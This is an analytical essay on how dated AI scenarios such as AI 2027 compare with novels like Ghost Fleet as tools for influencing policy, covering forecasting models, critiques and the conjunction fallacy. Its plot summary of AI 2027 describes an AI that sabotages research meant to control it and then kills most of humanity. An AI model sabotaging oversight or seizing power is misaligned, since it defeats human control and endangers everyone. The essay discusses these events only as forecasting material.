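# Dated AI Scenarios and Novels as Ways to Influence Government Policy

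## What a dated scenario is and how it differs from a novel

Writers who want a government to act on a future danger can write a dated scenario, or they can write a novel or film. A dated scenario is a narrative of future events, with dates and sources, offered as a forecast. Its plot can be nearly the same as that of a novel or film. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an American company's artificial intelligence (AI) learns to improve itself, develops its own aims and, in 2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the computer network Skynet turns on humanity, and the war scenes take place in 2029. Cameron sold his film as entertainment, so he will not have made a failed forecast if 2029 passes without Skynet. Kokotajlo and colleagues stated that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and invited readers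 who disagreed to bet against them.

### The parts of the scenario

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. In its launch post, *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project called it a "scenario forecast", which is a fair label for a hybrid.

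The story is told in dated chapters, which cover several months each in 2025 and 2026, a single month each through 2027, and then whole years up to 2030. Lifland retells the plot in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Until the end of 2026, AI systems mostly get better at writing software and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating coding, and China steals the leading company's model. Within about a year the systems go from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company people votes on whether to keep racing China or slow down.

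The leading company in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, is fictional. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they did not want to single out a real company, and they put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. This novelist's device makes the scenario less accurate. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the real laboratories are very close together, so a story with one clear front-runner gets the race wrong.

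Much of the factual detail is in numbered footnotes and in a side panel whose figures change as the reader scrolls. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. In the footnote to that claim, Kokotajlo and colleagues count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and have China's stock rise from 1.5 million to 3 million in a year, with 450,000 from smuggling, 800,000 from Huawei and 250,000 from legal imports. A reader who thinks the smuggling figure is too high can dispute that number and work out how changing it would affect the total.

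Behind the story stand five longer research supplements. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page pairs each with the claim it supports:

- Compute: by 2027 companies train AI with 1,000 times the computing power that went into GPT-4, and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants internally.
- Timelines: AI with superhuman coding ability arrives in 2027.
- Takeoff: general superintelligence follows in 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder.
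- AI goals: superhuman AIs will not have the goals that their developers intended.
- Security: spies steal the models and the most valuable algorithmic secrets.

The story came only partly from these models. Lifland told Filan that the team worked out the compute numbers early and used them in the narrative, and that it listed hypotheses about the AI's goals before choosing one. The team did most of the work on timelines and takeoff later. That work affected the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly give the team's reasons for dates already in the draft. The match between the story and the models is therefore not a second, independent piece of evidence.

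After the committee's vote, the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, it pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, and the American AIs turn out to be aligned, meaning they pursue the goals people intended. The authors wrote the race ending first and think it more likely. Lifland told Filan that they added the other partly to find out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending with a pause longer than two or three months, but couldn't come up with one whose geopolitics they found believable. Harms considers even the published slowdown ending an exercise in hope.

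Kokotajlo and colleagues did not mean either branch as advice. In another footnote, they observe that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and they deny doing so. Still, accuracy was not their only aim. Lifland told Filan that a scenario reaches a wide audience and feels more pressing than an abstract argument. They are also more confident in some parts of the story than in others. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Lifland recalled giving the particular goals they wrote for the AI a chance of maybe 10% or 20%. They assert the rough date and the shape of events, and most of the detail is there to illustrate them.

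### Three tests for telling the forms apart

Dated scenarios and novels differ in whether the author claims that the events will happen, or are at least the most likely course, whether the events have dates, and whether readers can trace the claims to sources.

A forecast passes all three tests and needs no plot. How useful its date is depends on how well the forecast event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

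In planning, a scenario describes a future that could happen, without claiming that it will. Planners usually write several. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) offer five in *Advanced AI* to help officials make decisions under deep uncertainty. The web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, shows that they built the set by varying whether AI-automated research brings fast growth or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control development. Each scenario has two possible paths, and nobody could claim that all ten endings will happen.

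A forecast-style scenario is a dated narrative of future events that cites sources and is presented as a forecast. *AI 2027* is the standard example.

Conventional fiction means novels and films with invented characters and plots, presented as stories. A date alone does little to distinguish a scenario from fiction. *The Terminator* has a date, but nobody claims its events will happen or cites sources for them.

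Documented fiction has invented characters too, but its author gives sources for the technologies and trends. Cole and Singer, in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, call it "useful fiction" or FICINT, short for fictional intelligence, and set rules for it. The story must take place in the real world and use only technologies that exist or are in development. The timeline should run no more than a generation or two ahead, and the author has to show the research. Their own novel *Burn-In* (2020) follows an FBI agent through a near-future Washington and cites a source for every mention of AI and robotics. Her augmented-reality glasses draw on face-recognition cameras everywhere, but her data network connects badly with the city police's older equipment because the two agencies have different budgets.

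These authors do not claim that the plot will happen. Their earlier novel about a war with China, *Ghost Fleet* (2015), has nearly 400 endnotes, according to the CIA's *Review Ghost Fleet*, but a review from the same year, Small Wars Journal's *Ghost Fleet* (2015), opens with their insistence that the novel is fiction, not a prediction.

| Form | Example | Does the author assert it? | Does it carry dates? | Does it cite sources? |
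|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Grace survey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scenario | *Advanced AI* | No, only as possible | Often | Often |
| Forecast-style scenario | *AI 2027* | Yes, as the likeliest course | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional fiction | *The Terminator* | No | Sometimes | No |
| Documented fiction | *Burn-In* | No, only the technology and trends | Loosely | Yes |

Some works fit more than one category. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028, by which time the S&P 500 has fallen 38% and American unemployment stands at 10.2%. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, states, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction". By the test of assertion, then, the essay is not a forecast, but readers classified it in different ways. Bloomberg's *Wall Street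 Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) calls it "a self-published work of fiction" that may have helped cause that week's dip in the market. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) first called it financial fiction, then wrote a few paragraphs later that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit. The trading firm Citadel Securities treated it as a forecast and responded with data showing that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, whereas the essay described software jobs collapsing.

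We still have to classify a work by what its author says it is, because readers could not agree on a category. But a writer who gives a month and a percentage for an imagined crash should expect some readers to skip the disclaimer.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second long scenario with a year in its title, is hard to classify because it describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* still makes one forecast, which is that superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030.

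### The most likely year and the middle year

When forecasters put a date on an event, they may mean the mode, which is the single most likely date, or the median, which is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The figures below show how far apart the two can be. They come from an imaginary forecaster asked in 2025 when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, will arrive.

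| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 6% | 7% |
| 2027 | 16% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 | 6% | 60% |
| 2032 | 5% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

The mode is 2027, the single year with the highest probability. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The median is later because AGI could arrive decades after the forecast was made but not before it. This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, but still gives a 77% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it.

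The median can change while the mode stays the same. Suppose disappointing news leads the forecaster to move five percentage points from 2029 to the last row. The mode is still 2027, but the running total is now 49% by 2030 and 55% by 2031, so the median moves from 2030 to 2031.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed while his team was writing the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 by publication in April. Lifland's was 2031. The scenario's first footnote warns that it depicts "something like our mode". Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The title gives only the year, and the authors later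 had to defend it.

The way such a story is written also makes it run fast. Harms points out that authors who ask at each step for the most plausible next event will leave out wars, tariffs and scandals, because each is unlikely in any given month. Some will happen anyway, and in his view they can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month of some very strange event. The most likely story for any one month has no such event, but over 24 months the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

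### Claims that an observation could refute

A claim is falsifiable if it is precise enough that a possible observation would show it to be wrong. In its chapter on late 2026, "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo et al.) says that 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington and that the stock market has gone up 30% that year. Both claims are falsifiable, though the second is slightly less precise because it doesn't specify an index. It is hard to think of an observation that would refute the same chapter's claim that people have come to see AI as "the next big thing".

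A falsifiable claim can still be unimportant. For example, the size of a crowd in Washington is weak evidence of whether superintelligence is close. Probabilities are also harder to test. The imaginary forecaster gave AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, and neither outcome would refute that forecast. It takes many such forecasts to show whether the percentages were any good. *The Terminator* can't be tested at all, because Cameron made no claim about what would really happen in 2029.

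### Four stages of policy influence

Policy influence is a change in what officials pay attention to, believe, put on the agenda or decide. Each of these changes needs its own evidence, but authors and journalists often treat proof of one as proof of the others.

Attention is the easiest to establish. It requires a record that a particular official read the text, watched the film or attended a briefing. Sales and page views are not enough because they do not show which officials read the text. *Ghost Fleet* got attention if Cole and Singer's account is accurate. They report that the head of the US Navy read it early and passed it to fellow admirals, and that more than 75 military and government organizations have invited them to give briefings on its lessons.

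Showing that a book changed an official's beliefs requires comparing them before and after he read it, since he may have picked it up because he already agreed with it. The best evidence is an experiment with a control group, followed by private notes from before and after the reading. Cole and Singer describe an admiral who said their novel had kept him up at night and scared him, partly because one of the book's notes showed that a threat to his own program was real. That is a report of changed belief, but it reaches the public through the novelists.

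Evidence that a story influenced the policy agenda would be a hearing, commissioned study, staff memo or draft bill on a subject officials had not taken up before, along with something connecting it to the story. According to the same account, the admiral's remark eventually led to an investigation into one of the weaknesses described in the novel. A document from that investigation mentioning the novel would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

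A decision leaves the clearest paper trail, such as a signed order, a vote or a budget line, but is the hardest effect to credit to a story. Crediting the story means showing that officials would have chosen differently without it, and most decisions have many causes. Cole and Singer list a $3.6 billion Navy program for unmanned ships, called "Ghost Fleet", among the effects of their novel. The name may well come from the novel, but it is weak evidence that the Navy wanted the ships because of the novel.

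Officials can also stop at any stage or skip one. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept the same forecast may make different decisions if, like a government official and a venture capitalist, they weigh security against innovation differently. Conversely, defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, so an official who thinks 2027 is the wrong year could still act on the scenario.

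## What footnotes and models add for an analyst

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, is the written standard for American intelligence analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's spy agencies, issued it and requires each agency to train its analysts in it every year and review their reports against it. Someone who has spent a career under this standard will probably read an outside group's scenario with the same habits, even though the directive does not bind novelists or nonprofits.

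Four of the directive's nine "tradecraft" standards matter most here. Analysts must identify their sources and describe their quality. They must state how likely an event is and explain why they are unsure. They must distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and explain what happens to a judgment if an assumption is wrong. They must also consider alternatives, particularly when they forecast trends.

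| Standard | *AI 2027* | *Ghost Fleet* | *The Terminator* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and their quality | Strong in the supplements | Strong for the weapons, absent for the war | None |
| Stated uncertainty | Wide ranges in the supplements, little in the story | None | None |
| Assumptions kept apart from evidence | Mostly | Only for technology | No |
| Alternatives | Two endings and several forecasters' dates | One war | One future |

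*AI 2027* does best on sources. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement that supports the date in the title, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain their reasoning beside nearly every number and admit where a trend rests on a few data points, which an analyst needs to know as much as the source.

The story conveys uncertainty much less well than its supplements do. Lifland and Jurkovic give ranges, some of which run past 2050, but someone who reads only the story sees one date. The directive even defines the words for likelihood, with "unlikely" meaning 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55% and "likely" 55–80%. Singer and Cole attach no likelihood term to the war in *Ghost Fleet*.

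Lifland and Jurkovic also list their assumptions: no pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. An analyst who expects a government slowdown can then expect a later date. *Ghost Fleet*'s notes help a reader separate real technology from invented events, which is more than most novels offer. But the plot depends on China and Russia choosing to attack the United States, and the reviewer for the CIA's journal complained that the book never explains how relations between the three countries reached that point.

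*AI 2027*'s two endings split only after superhuman AI has arrived, so neither shows AI progress stalling. Readers have to go to the supplement for that possibility.

Both works also fit poorly with the directive's rule that analysts must not shape a judgment to advocate a policy. Hsu reports in *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars* that Singer and Cole wrote the novel to reach people who could influence future wars. The *AI 2027* team wanted to be accurate, but also to make the danger feel pressing. An analyst would want to know these aims before relying on either work.

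The standards have gaps. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), agencies have used "confidence" inconsistently because the directive did not define levels of it. *The Terminator* meets none of the four standards, so it gives an analyst nothing to check.

### How the model reached 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With 5% of its computing power, the leading company could run 30 of these AI agents for every human research engineer it employs, and each would finish coding work 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI does not have to be good at deciding which research to do.

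Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an AI's success rate falls below a chosen level. That length is the AI's time horizon. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic needed to know how many times the horizon would have to double and how long each doubling would take.

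Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess the end point, and their guesses were far apart. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects that take people about six months. But METR's tasks come with better feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were not the very best, so he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's end point was about 16 doublings away and Jurkovic's about 10.

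METR's data showed the horizon doubling every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. Then they had to decide whether that pace would hold. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. The authors call the accelerating case "superexponential". In that case *n* doublings take

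4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

For Lifland's 16.3 doublings this comes to 37 months, against 73 at a steady pace.

Three adjustments follow. The first adds 4 months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough. The second subtracts about 1 month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. The third and largest accounts for AI's help with AI research. Lifland estimated that AI was already making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and applied the speedup only to the algorithmic half.

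The table puts Lifland's middle values through these steps once. It is a rough calculation, but it shows which steps matter.

| Step | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Add time to become fast and cheap | 77 months | 41 months |
| Allow for AI's help with research | 40 months | 21 months |
| Subtract the companies' internal lead | 39 months | 20 months |
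| Arrival, counting from March 2025 | Mid-2028 | Late 2026 |

The actual model runs the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers from their ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, between the two dates in the table, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The mode was 2026.

METR's measurements supply the starting point and a rough speed. The required horizon, the shape of the curve and the size of the research speedup are the authors' estimates, and changing them can move the forecast date from 2026 to the 2030s.

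Lifland put more weight on the second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when an AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also built. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between doing well on that test and doing the real job, such as coping with very large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The gap estimates rely even more openly on personal judgment. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed several ranges, had OpenAI's o3-mini model multiply them, got 0.8 to 45 months and kept the result because it "seems roughly right". His median by this method was December 2028. After allowing for everything outside the models, he said 2030.

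### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. In the formula above, the total can never exceed 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however many doublings the AI needs. On that curve an AI can do tasks of any length at all by the end of 2028. It also hardly matters how capable the AI is at the start. If Claude's horizon in March 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, the steady curve would reach Lifland's end point 44 months later, but the accelerating curve would reach it only 5 months later. titotal thought that a curve this strange needed strong evidence, and that the authors had given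 very little. Lifland's answer, in a note he added to the supplement, is that the starting point and the curve go together. Someone who thinks AI is starting from a much shorter horizon should also give less weight to acceleration.

The data do not determine which curve is right. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's measurements, and on these curves superhuman coding arrives anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on its own blog.

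titotal also ran the model backward, which is a cheap test of any forecasting model. It implied that in earlier years AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause turned out to be a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the speed of algorithmic research by 3.06, when Lifland had meant it to be 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median back by about nine months.

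Another complaint concerned the RE-Bench step. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores, which gave a date of 2026, but the simulation used each forecaster's own range instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit also assumed that scores would level off around 2.0, well above the 1.5 they took as the best human's level. They wrote that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried ceilings close to 2.0. With a ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never reach the best human's level. The authors say they had printed their adjusted ranges and never claimed to use the raw fit, but they accept that the text was unclear and have changed it.

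The *AI 2027* website also had a graph showing METR's data points with a curve rising through them to superhuman coding in March 2027, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later compared newly released models with that curve. The curve didn't come from the forecasting model. Lifland had drawn a simplified version in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% faster than the last, and a bug made even that version wrong. It showed faster progress in 2025 than nearly all the forecasting model's runs that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. The authors apologized and explained that Lifland had meant to plot a curve from the real model but ran out of time. They also pointed out that the mistake had worked against them, since new AI models would have looked further ahead of schedule against the real model's lower curve. That is a reasonable defense against the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't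 help an analyst who took the graph for the model's output, and the directive's standards apply to charts as well as text.

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had found other problems. The corrections they prompted, along with a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In the directive's vocabulary, the forecast moved from the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely" to "unlikely". The median wait from publication in April 2025 grew from 28 months to 55. The authors call corrections of this size normal in a young field. If they are right, and they may well be, an analyst should not have treated the original date as accurate even to within two years.

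They kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more than 45%. The time horizon measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an unlimited horizon. They argue that an AI can reach that point with finite computing power and algorithmic progress only if the horizon's doublings speed up. They add that the skills for a 1,000-year task and a 2,000-year task overlap much more than those for a one-minute task and a two-minute task. I find this a fairly convincing case for acceleration at some point.

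 It gives much less support to a 10% speedup with every doubling, starting in March 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to use such a model to make decisions. titotal, who was used to physics, thought people should not base decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a record of matching data. The authors replied that people have to guess when AI will reach certain abilities anyway. In their view, someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AI will be able to do legal work, even without writing down a number, and a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors agreed, and added that such plans have to cover the possibility that AGI comes soon. An official can make such plans without deciding which forecast curve is right.

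### FutureSearch's later dates

The supplement had included a dissenting forecast from the start. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applied the benchmarks-and-gaps method with its own numbers and got a median of 2032, or 2033 after allowing for outside factors. The middle estimates for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, show where the extra years came from.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
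|---|---|---|
| Handling month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about long tasks, the one gap that METR's trend measures directly, and more pessimistic about everything else. On feedback, it pointed out that AI agents taking RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An AI that relies so much on a score may do badly on work that isn't scored.

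The last row is an allowance for things nobody thought of. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explained that it is hard to consider every factor when working inside a model. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes a harsher version of this point, that forecasters who list the gaps between a test and a real job tend to discover more once AI has closed the first ones. One reply was that earlier tests were usually obviously far from the real job, while this one is less obviously so. If the harsher view is right, 14.7 months may still be too few.

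For an analyst, this disagreement is probably the most useful thing in the supplement. The directive requires analysts to weigh alternatives, and the supplement shows two sets of forecasters using the same method and reaching dates about four years apart, with their reasons side by side. A novel can include a skeptical character, but readers can't work out how many years that skepticism would add to a forecast.

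A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the company's forecast from 2032 to 2031. The company still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government, but was less sure how much they would slow progress. By then, METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed.

Most of the update, however, is about resemblances between the story and the news. In the scenario, an AI trained to write code becomes good at hacking as a side effect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. In May 2027 of the scenario, the company also sidelines people sympathetic to AI safety. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary labeled an entire company,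 Anthropic, a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge blocked the move.

FutureSearch admitted it could not measure how many of the story's details had come true. The hacking example is relevant to how quickly coding ability is growing. The quarrel with the Pentagon is weak evidence of when a superhuman coder will arrive, and the two events are only loosely alike. Even professional forecasters who had made their own estimates seem to have found the story's details hard to ignore.

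### What *Ghost Fleet*'s 400 endnotes support

Singer and Cole support *Ghost Fleet* with notes but no model. The notes fill 27 pages, according to *Telling Tales*, an article about the company the two later founded. Hsu reports that the notes cite interviews with fighter pilots, Navy captains, Chinese military leaders and hackers from the group Anonymous.

Cole and Singer hold documented fiction to the research standards of nonfiction, with archival research, surveys of experts and interviews. They contrast this with the CIA's use of Hollywood writers as advisers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The writers knew nothing about al-Qaeda and, by Cole and Singer's account, came up with movie plots but offered little insight into real terrorist plots. Cole and Singer are promoting a rival method, so their account isn't neutral, but it is easy to believe that inventing a plot and assessing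 a threat are different skills.

The notes support a narrower claim than the plot makes. In the novel, malware hidden in computer chips disables American communications and weapons, China finds a way to destroy nuclear missile submarines at sea, and Hawaii falls. A note can show that somebody has tested a particular cyberattack, but not that the attack would work across the whole American military on the same morning, and still less that Beijing would order it. Another 400 notes on weapons would not make war more likely, although so much detail can make it seem more likely to a reader (the conjunction fallacy).

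Singer and Cole are not always careful about this difference. In *Traveling Back to Look Ahead at the Future of War*, an article for Writer's Digest, they promised "400 endnotes that show how real it all is", which would include the fictional war. Their next sentence accurately limits the claim to technologies and trends.

The narrower claim is enough for some officials. The admiral who lost sleep over the novel did not have to believe that China would invade Hawaii, because fixing the weakness in his program would make sense even if the chance of war were small. But an official deciding how much of the defense budget should go to a war with China needs to know how likely that war is, and *Ghost Fleet*'s notes don't help estimate that.

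Novelists also use notes to draw readers into a story, an effect that analysts should be wary of. Connie Frizzell (2016), in the *Naval War College Review*, began her review of the novel with Coleridge's "willing suspension of disbelief" and described the author's job as keeping readers inside a world they know to be false. Cole and Singer write that references add to a story's credibility and can heighten the experience. That is a good reason to put them in a thriller, but an analyst is supposed to withhold belief until the evidence is good enough.

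### Unearned authority or a way to find errors

titotal suspected that *AI 2027* had spread because it joined a gripping story to research that looked rigorous, and that a casual reader would see the graphs and assume that the forecast followed from solid evidence. The authors answered that they had called the scenario a "best guess", only "informed by" trends and other work, and had described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task. Neither side tested what readers actually took from the site. But the authors did later add a notice to the supplement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", so they evidently thought that some readers needed telling.

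Analysts' own sourcing conventions could lead them to misread the notes in a novel. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires them to document their sources and encourages them to add a statement on the sources' overall quality. *Show Your Work*, a guide to those rules, says analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. A reader used to that convention may see a note number in a novel and assume that the source supports the event in the sentence, when it covers only the weapon.

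The best reply to titotal's critique is that published code and parameters made it possible. *AI 2027* included both, so an outsider could run the model backward and find a bug that changed the forecast by nine months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought the process should work this way, with someone posting a detailed wrong answer, attracting detailed criticism, and then making the model less wrong. *The Terminator* has no model to check. *Ghost Fleet* is somewhere in between, since a reader can look up a source and find that it does not support the weapon described, but cannot rerun a calculation for the war.

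Still, somebody has to do the checking, and it is hard. *AI 2027* says that hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, yet the bug survived. In *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, another reader recalls opening the simulation code and setting the chance of acceleration to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Even that reader missed many of the problems that titotal found, and an analyst with only an afternoon to spare would probably miss them too.

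Corrections also come late. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, titotal's critique in June, and the full reply and the notice about intuitive judgment in December. An official who read the story in its first weeks and briefed a superior would have passed on a date supported by a model whose forecast later moved by more than two years. The footnotes let readers find the error, but for those eight months they also made the date look firmer than it was.

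## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Details and footnotes can make a scenario look more certain than it is. Every event an author adds to a story lowers the chance that the whole story will come true, or at best leaves it unchanged, but readers often feel that added events make the story more likely.

Two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Every future in which China steals an American AI model and someone leaks a memo about it is also a future in which China steals the model. This rule holds whether or not the events are connected.

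The probability of a whole chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has an 80% chance, a chain of two steps has a 64% chance.

| Steps in the story | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

A ten-step story has an even chance of coming true only if each step is about 93% likely. A story can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is plausible.

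### The forecasters in Istanbul

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. The best-known test of it is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability partly by resemblance, and Linda's description resembles their idea of a feminist.

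Tversky and Kahneman's test of professional forecasters is closer to what an official does with a scenario. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

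Tversky and Kahneman got the same pattern from a second question at the congress and from a group of Canadian students.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

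When people estimate the chance that the Soviets will invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union will then break off diplomatic relations, they may find it easier to ask how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That likelihood is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for both events together.

No forecaster saw both versions, though, so none of them contradicted himself. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered, in which case their estimate could be reasonable and the other group's too low. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other results fit this reading. They thought the oil effect was smaller because anyone asked about a big drop in consumption will think of high prices anyway. They also found that adding a motive to a crime tends to make the crime seem more likely if the motive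 is plausible but not obvious. When students read about a businessman under investigation, they ranked it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee.

The students who answered the Linda question saw both descriptions, so an overlooked route can't explain their answers. Readers of *AI 2027* probably both learn of a route they had overlooked and make the same mistake as the students. Someone who had never thought about AI speeding up AI research has a good reason to raise their estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030, but no reason to think that superintelligence by 2030 with a stolen model and a leaked memo is more likely than superintelligence by 2030 with or without those events.

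Expertise didn't protect people much from this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked practicing physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms, and on average 91% ranked a likely and an unlikely symptom together above the unlikely one alone. Training in statistics helped when the question made the overlap obvious. In one such version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. When the two descriptions were mixed into a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the same error.

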